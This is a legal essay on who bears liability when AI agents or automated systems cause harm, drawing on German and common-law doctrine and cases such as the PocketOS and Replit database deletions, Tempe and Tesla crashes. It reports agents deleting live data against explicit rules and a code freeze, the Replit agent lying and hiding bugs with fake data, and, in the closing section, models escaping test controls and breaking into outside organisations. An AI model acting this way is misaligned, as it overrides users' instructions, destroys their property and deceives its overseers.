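Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability highly unusual. The ruling has limits, though. The case was a civil claim for an injunction, which requires no fault in German law, so the court did not have to decide whether anyone at Google had been careless. The German word for "attributable" is also used in objective imputation, but here it meant only that the text counted as Google's statement. The argument about sole control fits an agent less well, because a laboratory may control the model, a software company the tools and a customer the task. Google said it would appeal, according to the news report *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026).

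The judges were far from treating the AI as a speaker. When they weighed the publishers' reputation against Google's freedom of expression, they gave Google's side less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it. They still treated the words as Google's for the purpose of liability.

### What would have to be true of a model

A model's action would count as a free act only if the model understood a rule as binding and could keep or break it for reasons. The PocketOS agent's confession is weak evidence that the rules could have stopped the agent, because the agent wrote it after the event. Philosophers disagree about how much more is needed. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, would give rights like those of group agents, such as companies, to artificial agents that are rational and interact with others. List (2021) also compares AI with group agents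 and thinks that AI systems might one day be responsible in a similar way. Until then, he would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they are built to function as moral agents or somebody else has taken on the liability.

A penalty would also have to reach the thing that acted, but one model runs as thousands of copies, and its developer may replace it within months. Gervais and Nay point out that an AI can change form in a way that makes punishment ineffective. In a civil case the model would need money, which is easier to arrange because the law of several American states already allows an AI to run a limited liability company. Roman law had a similar arrangement. Mukherjee and Chang note that a slave could trade with a fund called the *peculium*, and that creditors could usually recover from the master only up to its value, unless the slave had acted on the master's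 orders. The danger is that a developer could put its riskiest agent in a company with an almost empty account. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out personhood for AI.

A model that met all these conditions would resemble a responsible adult whom a company had trained, equipped and sent to work. A civil court would still make the company pay for harm the model caused on the job. Under the German principle of trust, a manager could rely on the model only as far as on human staff. A manager who had left out the access limits would still be careless, and one who had taken every reasonable precaution would be acquitted whether or not the model met the conditions.

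## How much risk may a developer or deployer lawfully create?

Anyone who releases an AI agent knows that it will sometimes misread a task. German criminal law does not treat that knowledge alone as negligence, because the same rule would make it negligent to sell cars. The danger that remains after people have taken the required care is a permitted risk, and nobody is guilty of the harm that comes from it. Most agent cases therefore depend on how much care the law required of the laboratory that trained the model or the company that gave it tools.

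In 1897 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, ruled on the case of a coachman who drove a horse known for trapping the reins under its tail. He had asked for a different horse, but his employer refused. The horse bolted, and a blacksmith suffered a broken leg. The coachman could foresee such an accident, but as Kızılırmak points out, negligence also required a failure to take proper care. The judges did not think the law could expect him to give up his job over the horse. An engineer who warns against releasing a model and is overruled is in a similar position, and a prosecutor would look next at whoever overruled the warning.

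### Where judges look for the line

If a statute or regulation fixes the required care, judges start there, as they did with the passing distance in the lorry case. For AI agents they seldom find such a figure, so they turn to technical standards written by private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. In the Goethe-Institut interview *Self-driving Cars A Question of Individual Cases?*, the legal researcher Max Tauschhuber notes that such standards are not laws, though ideally they match what the law requires.

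Following a standard is good but not conclusive evidence of care. Kızılırmak warns that a company can meet the industry's benchmarks and still be criminally negligent. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, adds that companies help to write the standards and may want them to be cheap to meet.

Common practice in a trade is even weaker evidence. In a 1932 American civil case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so they missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A software company therefore can't defend a missing approval step merely by showing that its competitors leave it out too.

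Where none of this gives an answer, the judge asks what a careful person in the defendant's role would have done, so duties differ by role. A careful laboratory tests how its model behaves when it meets an obstacle, while a careful software company limits what the model can reach. Kızılırmak holds programmers to a higher standard than laypeople because they can judge the dangers better. A small company can't excuse itself by saying it lacked the expertise, since taking on a dangerous job without the necessary skill is itself careless.

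The careful person also weighs the danger against the benefit. In 2015, the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf argued at the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, a German conference on road traffic law, that the state has a duty to protect life and so should not needlessly hinder technology that demonstrably saves lives. He was thinking of automated driving, since experts attribute up to 90 per cent of road accidents to human error. In *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, Hörnle also counts social benefit when setting the standard of care, and warns against a standard so strict that it holds back progress. An agent that tidies order lists only saves time, so it can justify much less danger to outsiders.

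American civil judges sometimes express this weighing in a formula that Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose the software company's agent wrongly deletes an outsider's records once in every 10,000 permanent deletions, at a cost of €60,000 each time. The expected loss is €6 per deletion. Asking an employee to approve each deletion takes ten seconds of their time, which costs about 10 cents. If employees stop 7 in 10 of the wrong deletions, this step saves an average of €4.20 per deletion. Leaving it out would be careless unless wrong deletions were rarer than about 1 in 420,000.

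The formula works less well when the loss is a life, which has no agreed price. It also ignores who benefits and who bears the risk, as when the fitter saved time by a choice that endangered the timber supplier.

### The car that drove on into Alzenau

The best-known German case on permitted risk and automation comes from 2012. A man was driving towards the Bavarian town of Alzenau in a car with a lane-keeping assistant when he lost consciousness, because of a stroke according to Tauschhuber or a heart attack according to Kızılırmak. He kept hold of the steering wheel and pulled it to the right. The car would have run into bushes and stopped, but the assistant steered it back onto the road. It drove into the town at high speed and killed a young woman and her child. Kızılırmak adds that it injured the child's father.

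The driver was not at fault, because nobody could have expected him to foresee the illness. Compensation was not a serious problem either, because in Germany the keeper of a car is liable for the harm it causes even if nobody was careless. Tauschhuber explains this as liability for bringing a permitted hazard into public space.

That left the manufacturer's staff as possible defendants in a criminal case. According to Kızılırmak, who relies on Hilgendorf's account, the Aschaffenburg prosecutors concluded that the manufacturer had not breached its duty of care. They based this on social adequacy, the idea that the law does not disapprove of conduct society accepts as normal, and on the protective purpose of the rule, the same limit that clears the driver who ran the red light. Hilgendorf has called this reasoning helpful but vague.

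The charge of vagueness is fair, because "socially adequate" describes a result without explaining how to reach it. Kızılırmak more usefully asks whether the manufacturer could foresee such accidents in general and whether it did everything the technology of the time allowed. In 2012 cars with simple lane-keeping systems could not take over from a driver who fell ill. Even a check for hands on the wheel might have failed, since the man was still gripping it. Cars can now deal with such emergencies, so a manufacturer that sold the 2012 system unchanged today would have a much weaker defence.

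If lane assistants prevent more deaths than they cause, that is a good reason to allow them, but it doesn't excuse a manufacturer for leaving out an affordable safeguard. The assistant also moved the danger from the driver to the woman and her child. Similarly, a software company can't answer the timber supplier by showing that its agent makes fewer mistakes than a human clerk, because the supplier's complaint is about the missing approval step, which would have made the agent safer still.

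### The exact mistake or the type of mistake?

German criminal courts require only that the harm and the main features of how it came about were foreseeable. Like English civil courts, they don't ask whether anyone could have foreseen exactly how it happened. Nobody at the car company could have predicted that a driver would collapse outside Alzenau and pull the wheel to the right, but drivers sometimes collapse, and a system that keeps the car moving is then dangerous.

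The outcome of a case can still depend on how lawyers describe the type of accident. A description as broad as "the agent does something harmful" makes every accident foreseeable, while one as narrow as "the agent mistakes a timber supplier's master records for a kitchen fitter's list" makes none foreseeable. A sensible description would have told a careful person what to do. For example, "the agent may permanently delete records that belong to someone else" points to access limits and approval steps. "AI is unpredictable" is too broad, because the only precaution it suggests is not to use AI.

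Gless and Wohlers (2019) call this difficulty the "foreseeable unforeseeability" of smart products. From it, Sachoulidou concludes that criminal negligence should not cover a harmful event that a system's own learning made unpredictable for the people behind it. She requires a specific fault that somebody could have prevented, beyond the general knowledge that products go wrong.

In Tauschhuber's example, a car with a parking assistant injures a child because dirt on the sensors hides the child from the system. The user, here the driver, may have thought that the system needed no watching, but a careful driver knows that sensors get dirty and that children play in car parks. The driver can therefore be negligent without knowing that the sensors were dirty that day.

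Published incidents change what counts as foreseeable. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within a day users had taught it to post abuse. Kızılırmak distinguishes developers' duties before Tay from their duties after it. Whether Microsoft should have expected the abuse was open to argument in 2016. By 2025, he writes, releasing a chatbot to the public without safeguards against harmful output was clearly a design flaw, so he does not treat the insults that the chatbot Grok posted in July 2025 as a repeat of Tay. Published cases of agents deleting live databases likewise make later deletions more foreseeable. A judge must still go by what was public when the company acted, because an accident looks more predictable afterwards.

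A developer's own tests mainly affect its own liability, because German judges take the accused's special knowledge into account. Suppose the laboratory behind the fitter's agent runs 10,000 trial tasks before release, and in 30 of them the model changes files it was told to leave alone. The laboratory can no longer say that such behaviour was unforeseeable. It could retrain the model or delay the release. If it releases the model anyway, it must at least tell deployers what it found, in enough detail for them to restrict the model's access.

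Publishing the result also changes the deployer's position. A software company that has read about the 30 cases and still gives the agent unlimited power to delete has little excuse. If the laboratory withholds the result, the software company may rely on the laboratory, and the case against the laboratory becomes stronger.

A laboratory that remains unaware of a risk because it never tested still breaches its duty, since a careful developer would test. It is harder to prove that this breach led to the harm. A prosecutor would have to show what the missing tests would have revealed, and that a careful laboratory would then have acted in a way that prevented the harm.

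### What a developer has to do after release

The leather spray case, BGHSt 37, 106, shows that the duty of care continues after the sale. From late 1980 a German company received reports that people who had used its spray suffered coughing, fever and fluid in the lungs. Some needed intensive care. The company changed the recipe, but the reports continued. In May 1981 the managing directors held a special meeting, where the chief chemist told them that tests had found nothing poisonous. After they decided to improve the warnings and to recall the spray only if further tests proved a defect, more customers fell ill.

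In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the directors' convictions for causing bodily harm. Although nobody had identified the harmful ingredient, the court accepted that the spray had caused the injuries because the trial judges had ruled out the other explanations. The directors had a duty to recall the spray because their company had put a dangerous product on the market, even if the original sale had not been careless. A director could not defend himself by arguing that the others would have outvoted him.

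A developer whose agents exceed their instructions may be in much the same position. Engineers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, just as the chemists couldn't explain the spray. After this judgment, a developer can't safely wait for an explanation while reports keep coming in.

| Duty | Leather spray company | Developer whose agents exceed their instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collect and investigate customers' complaints | Collect incident reports, look for patterns across customers, repeat the tests |
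| Warn | Tell customers and shops about the lung injuries | Tell deployers which actions went wrong, in what conditions, and which permissions to remove |
| Recall | Stop sales and take cans back from shops and customers | Switch off the dangerous tools, return to an earlier version, or withdraw the model |

Kızılırmak notes that developers can usually correct software errors with an update that reaches all users quickly, and Sachoulidou would consider a duty to monitor after sale particularly for products that receive updates. A company that could have fixed a problem overnight will struggle to justify waiting months. But withdrawing a model can also cause harm, for example if a hospital's systems depend on it, so a careful developer may have to restrict it in stages. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the model or correct its mistakes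 later, so it should take more care before release.

Deployers also have duties. The software company in the supplier case can see which tools its agent uses, while the laboratory may be unable to. If another customer reports a wrongful deletion, the company has to act without waiting for a new model.

Knowledge can also turn negligence into intent. German courts find intent where a person recognises that harm is possible and accepts it, and they treated the injuries after the May 1981 meeting as intentional. Deleting other people's data is a crime in Germany only if it is deliberate, so a manager who keeps selling an agent after repeated reports of wiped records could in principle commit that offence. Sachoulidou reports doubts about going this far, because a general awareness that a system may do damage may not be enough for intent, but a manager who has received repeated reports of the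 same failure knows much more than that.

### Punishing the release itself

Duties that judges work out case by case give developers little guidance in advance. Münster's *Bestrafte Innovation?* ("Punished innovation?", 2022) discusses the risk of prosecution as an obstacle to innovation. He examines whether the negligence offences are precise enough for makers of autonomous systems, given that the German constitution requires the law to define a crime before anyone commits it. The remedies he considers include tying the duty of care strictly to rules outside criminal law and leaving the courts to define it more openly.

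The worry is reasonable, but it also applies to surgeons and builders, and the law has not exempted them. Uncertainty is most troubling in new work, where there are no earlier incidents to learn from. A developer whose agents have already deleted other people's records several times knows well enough what it has to prevent.

Sachoulidou compares two ways of dealing with the uncertainty, one of which is to rely on permitted risk. Under that approach, some victims will see nobody punished. She accepts this gap only as long as developers keep closely to the state of the art, and would reopen the question if the precautions turned out not to work. The main difficulty she sees is that legislators have to decide how much danger to tolerate before they know AI systems, or their risks, as a normal part of life.

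The other is to create new endangerment offences, which, like drink-driving, can be committed without harming anyone. Legislators might make it a crime to release a system that has unlimited capacity to learn and lacks sufficient safeguards. Judges would no longer need to trace the harm to a particular person's mistake. In the hospital case, the engineer's guilt would not depend on whether the nurse would have stopped the deletion or whether a patient died.

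Sachoulidou warns that such offences could discourage the development of systems that improve by learning, and could stretch criminal law beyond its proper role as a last resort. She also doubts that most EU states have the technical knowledge to draft them, and the EU's own powers over criminal law are limited. She still favours regulation.

Such an offence would need to give developers a limit they can know in advance, as drink-driving law does for drivers. German courts treat a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.11 per cent as unfit to drive. "Sufficient safeguards" has no such figure, so the offence would leave developers with the same uncertainty and remove the requirement that somebody was hurt. A narrower offence, such as releasing an agent that can, without anyone's approval, permanently delete hospital records, would avoid much of the problem.

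### The EU AI Act and two American bills

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets some duties in advance. Its most detailed rules cover high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until what remains is acceptable. This writes permitted risk into statute, though someone still has to interpret "acceptable". Providers must also make human oversight possible, monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. Businesses that use the systems must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee them.

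The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them to as late as December 2027. A court therefore has to check which duties were binding on the day of the harm. It could still treat a duty that was not yet binding as evidence of what careful companies do.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on their models information about what the models can and can't do. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents.

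The Act would help the timber supplier only a little. Ordering timber is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the software company would have few duties. The laboratory would have to describe its model's limits, and if it left out wrongful deletions it knew about, that would be strong evidence of carelessness. But the Act gives the supplier no claim for damages. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make civil claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

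In the United States, the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. Legal experts doubt that existing law achieves this. Law professor Gabriel Weil fears that nobody might be liable when an agent does something for which a human could be prosecuted.

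Two proposals in Congress respond to that concern in different ways. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would require developers to set reasonable limits on how well their models can hack, and would hold them liable if they don't. Courts would still decide what is reasonable, using the same evidence of standards, practice and test results. The bill would matter most when an agent breaks into somebody's systems. It would probably not help the timber supplier, because the agent deleted the records using access that people had given it.

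Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, so their liability would no longer depend on whether the risk they created was permitted or disapproved. The supplier could sue the laboratory without proving that better training was possible, which is the hardest part of its case under present law. It would still have to link the loss to the model, and the laboratory would reply that the deletion happened because the software company had left out the approval step.

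German law already has this arrangement for cars. After the Alzenau accident, the victims' family could claim compensation even though prosecutors had found nobody at fault. A rule like Trahan's would do the same for AI without changing criminal liability. The drawback is that a careful developer pays as much as a careless one for the same harm, so the developer's reason to take care is that fewer accidents mean fewer claims. Bills not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

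## Does a user who approves or fails to supervise take the blame?

Developers and deployers accused of carelessness often answer that a person should have been watching the agent. That person may have approved the harmful step, missed it, or given the agent so much access that it never had to ask permission. The strength of this defense depends partly on who was hurt. A user who loses data at least chose the agent, while a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car had no say in its use.

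### Two deleted databases

PocketOS was both the user and a victim when a Cursor agent deleted its database on 24 April 2026. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, published the next day. The agent ran into a credential problem in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, and deleted a volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used a key that Crane had created for adding and removing web domains, and he had no idea that the key could also delete live data.

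Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they were lost too, and the latest copy Crane could use was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane had written safety rules for the project, and Cursor's built-in instructions contained similar ones. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards forbade irreversible commands in Git, a version-control program, unless the user asked for them. Crane had not asked for any deletion, and someone who forbids irreversible Git commands plainly also wants to avoid the greater danger of deleting a storage volume, even though that is not a Git command.

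Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says the key gave access to the whole account and that narrower kinds existed, but concedes that the process of creating a key did not make the choice obvious. Crane maintains that every key gave full access and that customers had asked for limited ones for years. A court would want to see the screen on which Crane created his key.

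Nine months earlier Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had spent more than 100 hours building an app by instructing an agent from the company Replit. He declared a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent deleted the live database anyway, with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It also wrongly wrote that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin restored it with a rollback function that Replit had already described in its documentation, according to The Stack.

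Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reports that he promised separate databases for testing and live use, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit also agreed to compensate Lemkin, according to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*.

### Who answers for the PocketOS deletion?

To put the parties through objective imputation, suppose again that careless deletion were a crime, and also that PocketOS's data had stayed lost.

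The case against Railway's staff is stronger than the headlines about a rogue AI suggest. When a customer deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard, the deletion took effect after 48 hours and the customer could undo it. When a program sent the same request, the volume was deleted at once. Railway already had a suitable safeguard but left it out where agents were most likely to act. The delay is meant to let people reverse mistaken deletions, and this was one. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so the delay would almost certainly have saved the data. That satisfies even the strict avoidability theory. A confirmation step would have protected the data less well, because an agent can type the confirmation itself.

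Railway's best defence is that it could trust customers to guard their keys and had documented that such deletions were permanent. But *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, concerns another customer who lost a volume on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window did not cover deletions by program. If staff dealt with that complaint before the 24th, they had a concrete warning and could no longer simply rely on customers to guard their keys.

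Cursor's weak point as the deployer is that it relied on written instructions, which make a forbidden step less likely, rather than an access limit, which makes it impossible. Whether this carelessness led to the loss depends on whether Crane had turned on the setting that lets the agent run commands without asking the user, which he doesn't say. If he had, Cursor would argue that he had removed the safeguard himself. If he had not, Cursor would have to explain how the command ran.

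Anthropic, the developer, would be the hardest to prosecute, because of the same problems of proof as with the laboratory in the supplier case. Crane postponed the question of the model's share of the blame and faulted Cursor, Railway and the backups.

PocketOS was careless too. Somebody left a powerful key in a file the agent could read, and the company had no recent copy of its data elsewhere. The blog post *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* (genxjamerican, 2026) argues that buying the most expensive model does not transfer the founder's share of accountability to his suppliers, and points out that Railway described its backups as a feature still under development. That criticism is fair, but PocketOS's carelessness would not clear the others of blame, just as the timber supplier's missing backup did not.

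The rental firms made none of these choices. To them, PocketOS was the business that used the AI, which is why the AI Incident Database lists it as the "deployer". According to Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law*, a New York litigator's introduction to AI disputes, American courts have so far consistently held the deploying company responsible. So if a rental firm had sued, PocketOS would have been the obvious defendant.

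### Did the users accept the risk?

Self-endangerment would clear the others if Crane or Lemkin had understood the danger and freely chosen it. Crane knew in general that agents can run destructive commands, since he had written a rule against them. But he had let the agent work on a test system and did not know that it could reach the live one. He was like the drug user who agreed to take cocaine and received heroin. He also did not control the harmful act, so he was closer to the passenger in the illegal car race than to the drivers.

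Lemkin's case is a closer call. Shortly before the deletion, he posted that the agent had been lying all day and covering up bugs with fake data, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. He kept using an agent he knew was unreliable, but he did not know that the version he was experimenting on shared a database with the live app. SaaStr asks whether this was "our fault", and perhaps a professional programmer would have checked. But Replit had designed the arrangement and sold it to people who were not programmers, so it understood the danger far better than he did. That gap in knowledge is enough to make his choice uninformed.

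Marketing can widen the gap. Replit called itself "the safest place for vibe coding" (programming by conversation with an AI). Common-law judges tend to dismiss such boasts as sales talk that no sensible buyer takes literally. Cursor's advertising was more specific. Crane quotes its promise of guardrails that can stop commands "that could alter or destroy production environments". A user who supervises less closely because he believes such a factual claim has not accepted the risk that it is false.

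A missing confirmation step also means that the user never decides about the deletion, so a defendant has no such decision to rely on. At most, Crane and Lemkin chose to work with an agent that might delete data.

The companies' contracts may still leave the loss with the user. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that tort law mostly deals with physical harm, so contracts govern most software losses, and developers use them to disclaim liability. By June 2025, Cursor had added a clause making users bear the risks of its AI's suggestions (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*). Under Cursor's current *Terms of Service*, anyone who turns on automatic execution assumes "all risks", expressly including data loss. The terms also limit Cursor's total liability to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater.

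Such a clause shows that the user agreed to bear a loss, but not that he knew what a domain key could do. Reworked observes that such disclaimers made commercial sense when a person reviewed every output before acting on it. Courts often refuse to enforce them against fraud claims, and German courts generally do not let standard terms exclude liability for gross negligence, even between businesses. Cursor's terms do not bind the rental firms, which never signed them.

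The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects that if a claim over the missing approval reached an American court as a product case, the judge would ask whether a safer design was feasible. Railway and Replit both changed their designs within days. Federal courts do not admit later repairs as proof of carelessness, but if the defendant denies that a precaution was feasible, they may admit the repairs to show that it was.

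### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver. Police said she had been watching a talent show on her phone, while her lawyers said she had only been listening to it. Federal investigators found that Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior" and relied on the operator to intervene (Fortune, 2019), though the system was not designed to alert her.

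In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the prosecutor gave no reasons. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, whether or not the harm occurs. No court therefore had to decide who caused Herzberg's death. Uber had settled with members of her family within weeks of the crash.

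The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the main cause, Motor Authority reports. But it also faulted Uber for poor oversight of its safety drivers and for doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop checking a machine that nearly always works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely looked at the recordings from inside the cars.

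A German prosecutor could have charged both Vasquez and an Uber manager. After such loose supervision, the manager could not have relied on the principle of trust. The open question would have been whether a safer design would have saved Herzberg. Volvo, which had built the car, later simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 runs and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Given those results, the manager's remaining defence would have been that she might not have survived the slower impact.

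### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a civil jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a crash that followed a similar lapse. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

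The claimants argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make sure they were paying attention. They also presented Elon Musk's public claims about the system to the jury. Electrek (2026) thinks this was right because Tesla had used those claims to sell the system. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much. Tesla blamed driver error (CBT News, *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*) and stressed that McGee had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

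Jurors found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, with a further $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The $329 million reported in some headlines includes McGee's share.

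In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was pending in July 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief in which Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the judges to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's own share of the compensation, that limit would leave about $128 million in punitive damages. Business groups also support Tesla, while the Washington Legal Foundation, in *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026), attacks only the punitive award, arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. Tesla could therefore win a large reduction without any ruling that McGee's lapse broke the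 chain of causation.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applies the term to a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed that the signal to close a valve had been sent, not that the valve had closed, and early accounts blamed the operators for misreading the situation. Elish argues that automation spreads control among many people and machines, but we still tend to blame the person nearest to the accident.

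The Tempe crash fits this description well. Uber had chosen the braking settings, crew size and level of supervision, but prosecutors charged only the person in the driver's seat.

The obvious reply is that Vasquez had accepted the job of watching the road. Uber paid her to do it, and investigators estimated that she looked away for about a third of the drive. A lifeguard who reads while a child drowns is not excused because the pool lacked better alarms. German law likewise imposes a special duty on people who take on the protection of others.

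The reply justifies blaming Vasquez, but it does not excuse Uber, since in criminal law one party's blame does not reduce another's. It also assumes that people can do the job. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which volunteers watched a clock-like dial for a rare double jump of the hand. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. A company that asks someone to stare for hours at a machine that almost never fails should expect lapses, whatever the contract requires.

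The rules of proof also make it easier to convict the operator. Police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided hitting Herzberg, so Vasquez's carelessness looked clearly linked to the death. To convict a manager, a prosecutor would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a second crew member or closer supervision would have prevented it. The operator can therefore be the only person convicted even if nobody wants to protect the company. Civil courts have a lower standard of proof, which gives an injured person a better chance of holding the designer liable.

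### When does a supervisor's lapse break the chain?

Ordinary inattention rarely breaks the chain of causation in either tradition, because careful designers know that people get distracted. Under section 34 of the American Restatement, a manufacturer remains liable despite a driver's lapse if such lapses were part of what made the design careless. The case against Tesla fits that description fairly well.

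A user who is reckless, rather than just inattentive, can be the only one to blame. In the English case of Wright v Lodge (1993), a driver carelessly left her broken-down car on a dual carriageway in fog. A lorry driver going recklessly fast hit it, swerved across the central reservation and crashed into vehicles on the other side. The Court of Appeal held the car's driver partly liable to her own passenger, but not to the people on the far carriageway, because only the lorry driver's recklessness had brought the lorry there. A safety driver who climbed into the back seat to sleep would be in a similar position to the lorry driver, unless the company had seen other drivers do it and done nothing.

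German judges would ask whether the company had concrete signs that its supervisors were not paying attention. Deployers of AI agents can easily find such signs in their logs, which record how long each approval took. If most employees approve a deletion within a second, the deployer knows they aren't reading what they approve. A company that keeps counting on those employees to catch mistakes can no longer rely on the principle of trust.

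The design also affects how much a supervisor can do. The Replit agent ignored Lemkin's orders, and SaaStr concluded that the product had no way to enforce a freeze. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A person who could not have stopped the harm in time has not failed to supervise, even if they were not watching.

### Three kinds of approval

A logged approval can mean very different things. Suppose the software company in the supplier case had required approval before the agent could delete anything.

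A person gives informed approval to a specific step only if they know what will happen and can refuse. If the screen had read "Permanently delete 214 records belonging to your supplier?" and the employee had read it and agreed, the deletion would be largely her doing. The software company could normally trust her to refuse, so it would have a good defence even though she was only careless. If the records had been the fitter's own, and the person who agreed had authority over them, the fitter would have chosen to lose them.

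If the screen had read "Tidy up 214 entries?" and had been the 300th request that day, the employee would have approved it out of routine. Reading 300 requests at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes, and few employers allow that much time. She may be careless, but she does not know what she is approving, so her click is not a free act. The company that designed the screen remains responsible if it could foresee such clicks. In a criminal case, the prosecutor would still have to prove that a clearer screen would have stopped her.

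Cursor's users can give the agent blanket permission to act without asking. This is a real choice, but the user is accepting a type of danger rather than approving a particular step. They accept the ordinary mistakes of a coding agent, such as broken code in a test project, but not dangers that the deployer knew about and the user did not.

| | German criminal courts | Common-law civil courts |
|---|---|---|
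| Informed yes to a specific step | Own loss: not attributed to others. Outsider's loss: attributed to the approver, and the deployer is normally cleared | Own loss: the claim fails or shrinks sharply. Outsider's loss: the approver or their employer pays, and the deployer usually does not |
| Routine click | The click does not clear the deployer, but proof that a better design would have worked may fail. An approver who was careless may be guilty too | The deployer and the approver's employer probably share the loss |
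| Blanket permission | Clears others only for dangers the user understood, and never for harm to outsiders | Contract terms may leave the user's own loss with the user. Outsiders can sue both user and deployer if both were careless |

English criminal courts would probably reach results close to the German ones, because a user who routinely clicks "approve" or gives blanket permission does not make the kind of informed choice that cleared Kennedy.

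The scope of a blanket permission will change as users learn more. In July 2025 Lemkin had few precedents to learn from. By November 2026 accidents like the one in the Tom's Hardware headline *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* were familiar. Someone who now gives an agent unrestricted access to their only copy of a file will find it harder to say they did not know what could happen, as will a deployer that still ships its agent without an undo function.

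## Who answers when a model under test breaks into a stranger's systems?

When a developer tests its own model, it usually sets the task, supplies the tools and watches the run. It can't blame a customer for approving the harmful step, and the victim doesn't know about the test. In the summer of 2026, it became public that models had entered strangers' systems during three sets of tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models escaped an environment that should have kept them offline and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations because a test environment run by a partner, Irregular, was online by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*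 (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but the models got round the controls | Open by mistake | Given on purpose |
| Whose test environment | OpenAI's | Irregular's | The institute's |
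| Usual safeguards against hacking | Reduced | Absent | Absent |
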